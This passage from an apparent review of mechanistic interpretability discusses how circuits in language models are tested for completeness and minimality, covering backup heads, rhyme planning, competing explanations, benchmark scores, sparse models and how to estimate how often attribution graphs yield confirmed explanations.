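Removing one part of a model at a time fails to find a circuit when its parts duplicate each other's work. Suppose a model outputs 1 if either of two units, A and B, is on, and both are on. Removing just one leaves the output at 1, so neither unit appears to matter.

| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |

Suppose two units, A and B, are both active, and either one is enough to make the model output 1. Removing just one of them doesn't change the output, so each seems irrelevant when tested alone, although together they are responsible for the whole output. The sufficiency test also misses the problem, because a circuit that contains only A still outputs 1 and gets a perfect score even though it omits B.

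To catch such omissions, Wang and colleagues proposed a *completeness* test. They remove the same set of parts K from the circuit and from the model, and compare what is left:

incompleteness(K) = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

If the circuit is A alone and K is also A, the circuit now outputs 0 while the model still outputs 1, which exposes the missing unit. The *minimality* test looks for the opposite mistake, parts that don't belong. For each part v, researchers look for some set K that makes the following difference large:

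|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

In the example, removing A has no effect while B is present, but it changes the output from 1 to 0 once B is removed as part of K, so A belongs in the circuit. All 26 heads in the IOI circuit passed this test, though some contributed only about 1% of the original score.

GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, which then seemed complete when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, most of the original score of 3.56, because the model was still compensating in ways the circuit didn't include.

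A smaller circuit without the backup heads was off by only 0.1 on the sufficiency test, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. A researcher who relied on that test alone would have had no reason to look for the backup heads.

Unlike the two units in the example, several of the backup heads start copying the right name only when the name movers are missing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so her throw seems to make no difference. One solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed, so that the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

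Later parts of a model can respond when a component is removed. To prevent this, a test can hold them at the values they had in the normal run. This reversed the ranking of the name movers and backup heads in the IOI circuit. With ordinary removal, the backup heads had an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. With other parts held fixed in a random selection of ways, the name movers had an effect of 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60.

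Ordinary removal estimates the effect of disabling the name movers, which matters to anyone who wants to change the model. Holding the backups fixed is better for finding out which heads produced the answer on a particular run, though it puts the model in a state it wouldn't normally enter.

Trying every combination of heads would take too long, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues train a program to propose sets of heads and learn from how much damage removing each set does. The program starts with large sets, which can include both a head and its backup, and gradually makes them smaller. On five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting circuits were more necessary and more specific to their task than those from gradient-based methods.

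Wang and colleagues also used their circuit to predict a mistake. If the model works by detecting repeated names, also repeating the right name should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating the wrong name once more had no such effect. They point out that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit, but a correct prediction about new inputs is still good evidence that an explanation applies beyond the sentences used to find it.

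### One task, several circuits

The IOI circuit comes from averages over many sentences, so it may not describe what the model does on any one of them. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt that a model answered correctly. They wrote 3,000 prompts using 15 wordings and named the person who gives the drink either first or second.

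Each of the three models Franco and colleagues studied had more than one circuit for the task, but the circuits fell into a small number of groups. In GPT-2 small, the groups depended mainly on the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they depended on the wording. The pattern was less clear in Gemma 2 2B, where finer details of the prompt also seemed to matter. For each group, the researchers chose the circuit most similar to the others as its representative.

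How different two circuits look depends on how closely one compares them. The groups were more distinct when the researchers compared the signals passed between parts than when they compared only the parts or only the connections. The model may therefore use many of the same heads for some prompts but send different information through them.

A circuit averaged over many prompts can pass a sufficiency test without matching the model's computation on a particular sentence. But if most prompts belong to a few groups, researchers could explain one prompt from each group in detail and reuse much of that explanation for the others. The prompts tested were all variations on one simple sentence, though, and ordinary text is far more varied.

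### Transcoder graphs against a known mechanism

Attribution graphs need an additional test because they describe a stand-in for the model. Researchers can check a graph by tracing a behaviour they already understand. For example, Goodfire's graph for the sentence about a war that began in 1711 was less tidy than the neurons already known to be involved.

The check also revealed a problem with labels. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" was active in ordinary text just before the larger of several years, so "greater than" seemed a good label. Goodfire then varied the starting year and calculated which numbers the feature promoted. It mostly promoted numbers above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after a start in 1790. Another feature promoted even numbers after odd years, and in ordinary text it was also active in phrases such as "pros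 and cons".

These are calculations of each feature's direct effect, not interventions on GPT-2. A feature that looks wrong alone may have a sensible effect in combination with others. Still, as with the addition features, text samples alone were a poor guide to what the feature did.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested labels by intervention. They automatically grouped the features in graphs for Gemma 2 2B, then tried to change the model's answer from one item to another, for instance to make it name a different state's capital. To do this, they suppressed the first item's groups and boosted the second's. As a control, they used the same number of randomly chosen features from the same layers.

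| Question | Pairs tested | Answer changed as intended, labelled groups | Answer changed as intended, random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The gap is large, and three random sets for each pair make a better control than Udell's single set. For the state capitals, choosing features by their influence in the graph instead of by their labels also did badly, at 4.2%. The labels therefore carry information about what the features do.

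The results are weaker evidence about the links. Birardi and Paulo searched for a suitable intervention strength and counted a success if intervening on any combination of the city, state and capital groups changed the answer. Boosting the features for "Austin" may produce "Austin" whether or not the model normally reaches that answer through "Texas". Swapping only the intermediate, as Anthropic's researchers did with Texas and California, gives the strongest support for a two-step account.

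### Does the model plan its rhymes?

Rhyming poetry shows how much depends on the exact test. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have written most of the second line and then picked a rhyme, or chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model planned ahead. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to lead up to it. They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. For example, adding "green" after "The silver moon casts its gentle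 light" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

This is impressive because the change came several words before the word it was meant to produce. But Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, notes that the original study found features for planned words in only about half the poems. Either the transcoder missed some plans or the model doesn't always make one. Jacopin also notes that the study did not report how strong its interventions were.

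In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen turned the idea into a test with two conditions. An internal representation of a future word counts as a plan if

1. it causes the model to produce that word more than one token later, which they call forward planning, and
2. it causes the model to write words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning.

The second condition excludes some cases that would otherwise look like planning. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" and later say it because of that representation. But it would have written "is" before "Austin" anyway, so it didn't adapt the sentence to the answer.

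A simple test of both conditions is whether a model chooses correctly between "a" and "an" before it writes the next word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because the next word is "accountant". Of the five Qwen3 models in this part of the study, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Its "accountant" features were active before it wrote the article. Removing such features made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five helped smaller models that had failed. The interventions hardly affected cases where "a" was correct, perhaps because "a" is the usual choice and needs no planning.

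Hanna and Ameisen tested whether their intervention on the "accountant" features worked only because those features happen to point in a similar direction to the word "an". They repeated the intervention with all other features frozen, so that only this direct effect remained. The intervention's effect became much weaker, which suggests that the plan mostly works through other features, such as those that promote "a" or "an".

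On poetry, the same models met the first condition but not the second. The researchers had them write a second line to follow each of 985 opening lines, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the features for one rhyming sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which met the first condition. To test the second, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, then had the model complete each while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. The model should have found that rhyme more easily from the altered line if the line had prepared for it, but it did about equally well with both.

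The circuits suggest that the Qwen3 models write most of the second line without a plan. Near its end, they attend back to the first line to retrieve the sound needed for the rhyme. The largest model occasionally prepared for a short phrase such as "in the night", but rarely for a whole line.

Other studies found that information about the rhyme can be present without having any effect. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where replacing the activation changes it. In all three model families it covers, a probe could read the rhyme at the line break, more easily in larger models. But the study found that only Gemma 3 27B made much use of this information. Around layer 30 of that model, control over the rhyme passed from the last word of the first line to the line break, and five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the transfer.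 The other models relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

*What's the plan?* (2026) describes a similar difference between Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both have a feature for words that rhyme with "night". In Gemma, the feature is also active at the line break before a rhyme is due, but not at the break after the couplet ends. In Llama, the feature isn't active at line breaks, and steering the model at line breaks doesn't change the rhyme.

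Jacopin looked for the original effect in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and did not find it at the line break. Boosting a word there made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples but left the rhyme at the end unchanged. He might have picked the wrong features, since he chose them by the words they promote and not from an attribution graph. So he also replaced the model's entire activation at the line break, at every layer, with the one from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

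These models are far smaller than Haiku, and Jacopin doesn't consider his result a refutation. Together, the studies suggest that only some models plan a whole line ahead, and that size isn't the only factor. A circuit that passes its tests in one model is at best a hypothesis about how another model works.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even within one model, an explanation that passes the tests may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

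A network can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second", and combine the results. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so they are competing hypotheses about what happens inside the network.

The researchers first looked for circuits that reproduced the network's output by themselves. They found many that did so perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. They then started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they swapped the neurons' values between inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms got perfect scores, each in several places in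 the network.

One reply is that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This seems reasonable for editing a model in familiar situations. It is less reassuring for safety, because two explanations that give the same predictions on every tested input could still give different predictions on an unfamiliar one.

One event can have several true explanations at different levels of detail, but Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification, so they can't all be true for that reason.

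People who want a unique explanation can adopt stricter criteria or require it to pass several kinds of test. The completeness test would reject competing circuits that leave out a duplicate the network also uses. More varied inputs could also help, since "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs to tell the candidates apart. Language models can take vastly more inputs, but they also have far too many possible circuits for anyone to list, so it is hard to say how serious the problem of competing explanations is at that scale.

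### What the benchmark scores mean

In *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, researchers can compare methods on four tasks and five models. One part of it measures how well a method locates circuits. A method ranks the connections in a model, and the benchmark tests circuits that keep different shares of them. If f(k) is the sufficiency of a circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, the two scores are

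CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well. CMD, the circuit-model distance, rewards circuits that do it exactly as well as the whole model, so lower is better.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a combination of four methods with the strongest standard method, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients.

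| Model and task | CPR, standard | CPR, combined | CMD, standard | CMD, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.89 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, IOI | 1.73 | 1.88 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 1.15 | 1.19 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

A CPR above 1 means the circuits did better than the model they came from. This is possible because models contain parts that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small, for example, has heads that lower the score of the name they attend to, which may prevent overconfidence. Leaving these heads out improves the circuit's score but makes it a worse description of the model. The two columns must come from different circuits, because a curve that averages 1.89 can't also stay within 0.02 of 1 on average. Combining methods raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83 while the average CMD stayed at 0.03, so it improved performance on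 the task without bringing the circuits closer to what the model does.

The CMD scores look close to perfect, but they are averages over all circuit sizes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that going from 50% to 51% of the parts counts as much as going from 1% to 2%, although nearly every method has already recovered the behaviour at 50%. They propose a score that gives more weight to very small circuits, the only ones a person could hope to read. Even with this score, the benchmark measures whether a method has found the right parts, not whether anyone can explain them.

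The other part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find a given variable, such as the position of the right answer, inside an activation. Researchers change the variable and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Mueller and colleagues found that a method trained on the variable did best, and that SAE features did no better than the raw coordinates of the activation, which they call "neurons". *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition, reports large improvements from methods that use non-linear functions to find the variable. Some caution is warranted because a more flexible function can also fit variables that the model doesn't use.

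Barez and colleagues write in their survey that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of "behavioural variance", but they cite no study in that sentence and don't define the term. The closest quantity they define is the unexplained variance of activations, which measures how well a method reconstructs a model's internal values, not how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

The survey's 60–80% figure is also not a measure of sufficiency. A circuit that scores too high on half of the sentences and too low on the other half can have a sufficiency of 100% and still predict individual answers badly. Published sufficiency scores also range more widely, from 87% for the IOI circuit to 21% for the agreement circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated. The 60–80% figure is best read as the survey's general impression.

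### Training models to have simpler circuits

All of these tests would be easier if circuits were smaller. To make them smaller, OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well.

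The circuits could still do the tasks when the researchers removed the rest of the model. Removing only the circuit, a tiny fraction of the model, severely damaged performance, which suggests that the rest of the model had no adequate backup. The researchers could make the circuits as accurate as they liked by adding connections, but this also made them larger.

Individual weights are also easier to interpret in weight-sparse transformers. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in these models each have their own explanation. Such weights were much less common in ordinary models, including Pythia-70M. In an ordinary model, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

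Setting a weight to zero removes a connection that the model could have used, so a sparse model has to be larger than an ordinary one to predict text equally well. OpenAI's researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas the models people use have billions. The method also requires training a new model, whose circuits may differ from those of an existing one.

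To connect sparse models to ordinary ones, the researchers trained some sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. They trained the pair so that a forward pass could switch between sparse and ordinary layers and still predict text well. If the translation is accurate enough, a circuit in the sparse model could help explain the ordinary one, but it would be a hypothesis that researchers would have to test on the ordinary model with the same interventions.

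## How often ordinary prompts yield a readable, confirmed circuit

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They add that the share is hard to quantify precisely, and they don't report how many prompts they tried or what counted as satisfying insight. The figure is useful as an experienced team's impression of its own success rate, but nobody can repeat the count or calculate a margin of error for it.

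The team mostly wrote short prompts to bring out a behaviour it wanted to study, such as two-step recall or rhyming, rather than drawing them at random from ordinary text. It calls the published cases a biased sample shaped by the limits of its tools. Prompts built around one clear behaviour are probably easier to trace than a random sentence from a web page. But "satisfying insight" may be a stricter standard than readability. On most prompts, many of the active features do something obvious, such as marking an addition problem as being about numbers, so a graph that correctly explained a dull prediction might not have counted as satisfying. The rate on ordinary text could therefore be higher or lower than a quarter.

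It is also unclear how many of the satisfying graphs would count as causally verified. The team ran interventions for its published case studies but doesn't report testing every graph it found satisfying.

Ameisen and colleagues found that the method fails when the important computation happens in attention, when error nodes dominate the graph because the text is oddly written, and when the explanation depends on inactive features. These situations are common, since ordinary documents often repeat names and users misspell words. Each graph also explains only one output token, so no single graph covers a behaviour that unfolds over several sentences.

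Other groups' samples are too small to narrow the range much. In GPT-2 small, Udell and his collaborators found a top feature that matched the prediction on two of five prompts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 85%.

### A thousand sentences from Wikipedia

In 2026, *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* used a much larger sample of ordinary text, tracing how Gemma 2 2B continued 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-5 mini described the features in each attribution graph and sorted them into groups, and GPT-5.4 rated how interesting each graph was. The researchers used the ratings to choose ten graphs to read themselves, and found two of them interesting.

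In one example, the model continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active although the sentence doesn't mention water, and when the model kept writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead. A simpler explanation is that "North Fork" is usually part of a river's name, so river features might activate on the phrase whatever comes next. Suppressing those features and checking whether the later words change would help decide between the two explanations.

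In the other graph, the model continued a sentence about a film that won "the Academy Award for Best" with "Animated". The graph contained separate groups of features for several award categories, as if the model were promoting several endings in parallel. The researchers don't report interventions on either graph, so both are still hypotheses.

The results don't show that 0.2% of Wikipedia sentences have readable circuits, because nobody read the other 990 graphs. The ratings also rewarded surprise more than legibility, since the researchers told GPT-5.4 to give the mechanism a low score when the groups were exactly the ones a person would guess. A correct but unsurprising account would probably have ended up among the 990.

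The sentences weren't typical of Wikipedia either. The researchers kept only positions where the model's top prediction matched the actual next word, that prediction's probability was at most 80%, and the word was neither a function word nor a short fragment. Only a few percent of candidates passed, mostly content words such as "superpowers" after "a nuclear arms race between the two". These filters make sense for finding interesting mechanisms, but a success rate on such a sample wouldn't apply to the positions they removed.

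### Mistakes on real tasks

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, came closer to real use. They collected 926 mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four benchmarks, including agent tasks whose inputs average more than 12,000 tokens. For each mistake, they looked for the first token at which the answer went wrong and for a better token that the model could have chosen instead. They then explained the difference

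Δ = score(wrong token) − score(better token)

by working backwards through the layers and dividing Δ among the parts that contributed to it. The method needs no transcoder, which makes long inputs manageable. But the nodes of its graphs are whole activation vectors, one for each layer and token position. Such a graph can show which word influenced the answer and at what depth, but not which concept carried the influence.

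| Benchmark | Task | Mistakes | Share suitable for tracing | Average input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

About 196 of the 926 mistakes, or 21%, qualified for analysis. Among other conditions, the better token had to put the model back on a correct path, and the model had to prefer the wrong token by a clear margin. Under these rules, the tracing can cover at most 21% of all the mistakes. The rest may well have explanations, but perhaps not ones that start from a single wrong token.

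Among the mistakes that qualified, success depended on the task. For instructions, agent tasks and code, seeing which input words had influenced the choice was usually enough. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare without any commas, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote one anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against that choice in this model, though it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B.

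In mathematics, even the full graph left a substantial share of the mistakes unexplained. In one, the model wrote that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about "1.4" and then gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. Tan and colleagues think explaining this error may require tracing individual neurons to see how the model estimated the power.

These explanations are easier to obtain than a circuit. The explanation that the model gave too little weight to "commas" is true and readable, but it nearly restates the mistake and doesn't explain why the instruction had so little effect. The causal evidence also concerns the input. Hiding about two of the highest-ranked tokens, on average, was enough to turn the model away from its error, which confirms that those words mattered but doesn't show what the model did with them.

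### What the existing scores leave out

Researchers can compute several scores for many prompts without reading any graphs. One is *top-token agreement*, the share of prompts on which the replacement model, running without corrections, picks the same next token as the original. It was about 50% for the 18-layer research model. The test is hard in one respect, because a single error anywhere in the network can change the answer. But the two models can pick the same token for different reasons, and the score doesn't measure whether anyone can interpret the features.

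*Loss recovered* is the share of the damage from removing some activations that a reconstruction repairs:

recovered = (L_removed − L_replaced) / (L_removed − L_original)

L_original is the model's normal loss, L_replaced is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_removed is its loss with the activations removed. The result depends heavily on how much removing the activations raises the loss. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with a reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40 (a rise in loss from 3.22 to 3.69). Their features would have recovered 90% of the increase in loss from removal if removing the activations raised the loss to 8, but only 52% if it raised the loss to 4.2. High percentages are easy to get in the residual stream, because removing it at one layer erases everything the model has computed up to that point.

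The completeness and replacement scores apply to attribution graphs. If b_t is the influence of node t on the output and e_t is the share of its input that comes from error nodes, then

completeness = Σ b_t (1 − e_t) / Σ b_t

The replacement score counts only influence that reaches the output from the prompt without passing through an error. If each link preserves the same share, a path of n links preserves roughly

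replacement ≈ completenessⁿ

On a prompt about countries and capitals, the average path had 2.3 links with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. The formula gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the first and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the second. Ameisen and colleagues report replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37, but for a different prompt, so the close match is partly luck.

The following table sets these values beside those from Birardi and Paulo and from Zhuo and colleagues.

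| Model | Prompts | Graph | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 18-layer model | One sample prompt | Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Anthropic's 18-layer model | The same prompt | Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Capital of the state containing Dallas | 458 features in automatic groups | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 2B | The same prompt | 21 features in human groups | 0.70 | 0.30 |
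| Qwen3-8B | 100 prompts whose next token had not appeared before | Cross-layer transcoder | | 0.62 |

The Gemma scores give credit only for features that belong to a labelled group, so they aren't comparable with the others, but they do show that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation. The automatic groups contain 22 times as many features as the human ones and score higher on both measures. When Birardi and Paulo used each version to change the model's answer for other states to "Austin", the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and the human groups for 38. The extra features raised the scores much more than they improved control over the model, and a reader has to make sense of all of them.

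Pruning a graph until it is small enough to read comfortably lowers its completeness score a good deal. For an acronym prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27.

Both scores also describe the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. One layer after an intervention, the overall changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the discrepancy grew over later layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test even though they reconstruct activations better, so improving the reconstruction doesn't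 guarantee a more accurate account of the mechanism.

### Designing a coverage study

To study coverage, researchers would need to choose a sample of text before anyone sees a graph. They could draw 200 documents at random from each of three sources, such as web pages, chats with an assistant and agent transcripts, and pick one token at random from each document. They should report a separate rate for each source, because an average would hide the differences. They would have to keep every token in the sample, including those the model got wrong or merely copied.

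An analyst, human or automated, would then have a fixed time to trace each token and write an account in ordinary words. Judges who had seen neither the graph nor the intervention results would use the account to predict those results. For the Dallas prompt, they might predict how suppressing the "Texas" features affects the "say a capital" features and the final answer.

Someone other than the analyst should choose the interventions and fix their strength in advance. The interventions should test the links that the account proposes as well as its labels. Researchers currently have more freedom. For example, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried an intervention at a range of layers and used the version with the largest effect. This is a sensible way to find out whether an effect exists, but it would inflate a pass rate.

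The researchers should also set the pass mark in advance. Suppose judges make ten predictions about each account, each with two possible outcomes, and need at least eight correct to pass it. Someone who guesses will pass 5.5% of the time, because 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences of right and wrong answers contain at least eight right ones. Guessing would produce about 11 passes in 200 prompts. If 25% of accounts passed, with good accounts always passing and bad ones passing only at the guessing rate, about 21% of all accounts would be good. With four equally likely outcomes for each prediction, the guesser's pass rate falls to about 0.04%.

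Even without an explanation of the circuit, a well-informed person could beat chance by guessing that suppressing "Texas" will make the model name some other state's capital. Another group of judges should therefore make the same predictions from the prompt alone. This would apply the standard testingthewaters proposes, that an explanation should tell us more than the prompt does. Researchers could also test accounts built from random features, matched for layer and strength, and accounts of a network with random parameters, where feature descriptions have scored well before. If judges predict almost as accurately from those accounts, the descriptions aren't contributing much.

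If 50 of 200 accounts passed, the estimate and its 95% margin of error would be

0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.25 ± 0.06

or about 19% to 31%. That would rule out a true rate of 10% or 50%, but it couldn't distinguish 22% from 28%. Halving the margin would take 800 prompts. Taking several tokens from each document would save effort, but they would count for less than the same number of separate documents, because tokens from one text tend to succeed or fail together.

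A quarter is also what one gets from several requirements that most prompts pass. Suppose that errors play a small enough part in the graph for 60% of all prompts, that a person could put the graph into words for 60% of all prompts, and that its predictions about interventions hold well enough for 70% of all prompts. If passing one requirement makes a prompt neither more nor less likely to pass the others, the share that passes everything is

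0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.25

If every prompt passed the last requirement, the share would rise only to 36%. To reach 50%, all three pass rates would have to rise to about 79%. But the requirements may not be independent. If the same simple prompts tend to pass all of them, the overall rate could be as high as 60%. Reporting the pass rate for each requirement would show whether researchers most need better transcoders, better descriptions or more faithful replacement models.

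### Counting prompts, tokens or computation

The same method can have very different rates depending on what one counts. Suppose a sample contains 100 short chats of 20 tokens each and 10 agent transcripts of 12,000 tokens each, and a method can explain 40% of the tokens in the chats but only 5% of those in the transcripts. If researchers pick one token at random from each text, they should expect a success rate of about 37%, because most of the texts are chats. If they count every token, the rate is

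(0.4 × 2,000 + 0.05 × 120,000) / 122,000 ≈ 5.6%

because nearly all of the tokens are in the transcripts. The first figure suits someone who wants to know how the method does on a typical text. The second is more relevant to someone who wants to follow everything a model does.

Counting every token also gives a lot of weight to easy ones. Much ordinary text consists of words such as "of" and the last fragments of words, which a model can often predict with near certainty. Explanations of these predictions may be simple, so including them could raise the rate without adding much insight. Ameisen and colleagues filtered out these tokens as "boring", which makes sense for comparing methods, but a figure that excludes them isn't a share of all tokens.

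One could also count the share of the computation that the accounts explain. If a quarter of prompts passed, and each account covered 30% of the influence on the output, as the human groups for the Dallas prompt did, the accounts would cover 7.5% of the total influence, and only for one token in each text. Hilton's figure of less than 0.01% refers to the inner workings of whole models, so it doesn't contradict a pass rate of 25%.

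### The choice of text

The same method can look almost perfect or almost useless depending on the choice of prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* tested an automatic pipeline on 100 questions about the capital of the state or country containing a given place. The pipeline produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. Interventions supported these groups, since boosting them made the right answer more likely and suppressing them made it less likely.

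They also ran the pipeline on about 200 addition problems in the same model. Of the 1,885 groups it produced, only 12 had names that described an arithmetic mechanism. Those 12 came from at most 12 different problems, or about 6% of the total. Most of the other groups had names such as "plus sign" or identified a digit.

The capital questions are easy partly because the intermediate step has a familiar name. A feature that is active on text about Texas gets the label "Texas", which is also the step a reader expects. When a model adds two numbers, the important intermediate steps are combinations, such as a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. A short description based on a few text samples will often miss such a combination, as happened when Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled the feature for 6 and 9.

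This advantage would disappear with the harder material testingthewaters suggests. One test is to invent a random process, give the model a list of observations from it and ask for the next one. The model can't have memorised the answer, and a reader can't fill in the missing steps from general knowledge. The post's other suggestions are strange tokens known to make models misbehave and the documents developers use to shape a model's character.

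A sample containing only hard prompts would be as unrepresentative as one containing only prompts about capital cities. Claims about ordinary use should be based on random text, while hard prompts show whether the method still works when people most need an explanation. Combining the two results into one figure would hide both, and the figure would depend mostly on how many prompts of each kind the researchers chose.

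### Automated description of graphs

The most obvious reason nobody has read hundreds of randomly chosen graphs is the labour involved. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. At that speed, one person would need 200 to 400 hours, or five to ten working weeks, to read 200 graphs, plus time to run the interventions.

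Automation greatly reduces this cost. The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* costs about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph with 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for one with 585. At those rates, describing 1,000 small graphs would cost around $50, and 200 large ones around $120. Running many interventions is also practical in small models, and Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 on Gemma 2 2B. Some tracing methods don't require training transcoders. Arora and colleagues trace the model's own neurons, and the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* needs only one forward pass, with no replacement model and no altered prompt.

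To check whether the automatic descriptions are good enough, the Wikipedia researchers compared their pipeline with human annotations of 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read the description of a group and tried to pick out the one feature among ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time with the human groups, 81 to 83% with automatic groups of similar size, and 22% with random groups. In another test, the model tried to recognise texts that activated the group's features. It scored about 82% with both human and automatic groups, and 55% with random groups.

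These tests measure whether the members of a group belong together, not whether the group explains the computation. On a sample of the addition graphs, the automatic groups scored 87% on the first test, even though almost none had a label that described a mechanism. "Plus sign", for example, is a coherent group but not a mechanism. The researchers reach the same conclusion. Their pipeline can't be expected to explain the links between features because, as they note, it sorts features by their descriptions and ignores those links, along with each feature's layer and position in the prompt.

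Neurons cost less to use than transcoder features, but they may also be harder to describe. When the researchers ran the pipeline on neurons, it grouped 22% of them, compared with 60% of transcoder features. On a prompt about the capital of the state containing Burlington, it found a "Vermont" group among the transcoder features but not among the neurons. The comparison is not quite even, because the neuron graphs had about three times as many nodes to sort, and the additional ones may have been less relevant. Still, a study that used neurons to save money might find fewer readable accounts for reasons that have little to do with the prompts.

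*ADAG* describes a system that makes more use of how the parts of a graph behave. For each neuron, it builds a profile by estimating how much each input word contributed to the neuron's activity and how the neuron affected each likely next token. It then groups neurons with similar profiles. One language model writes descriptions of each group, and another uses them to predict the group's profile. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

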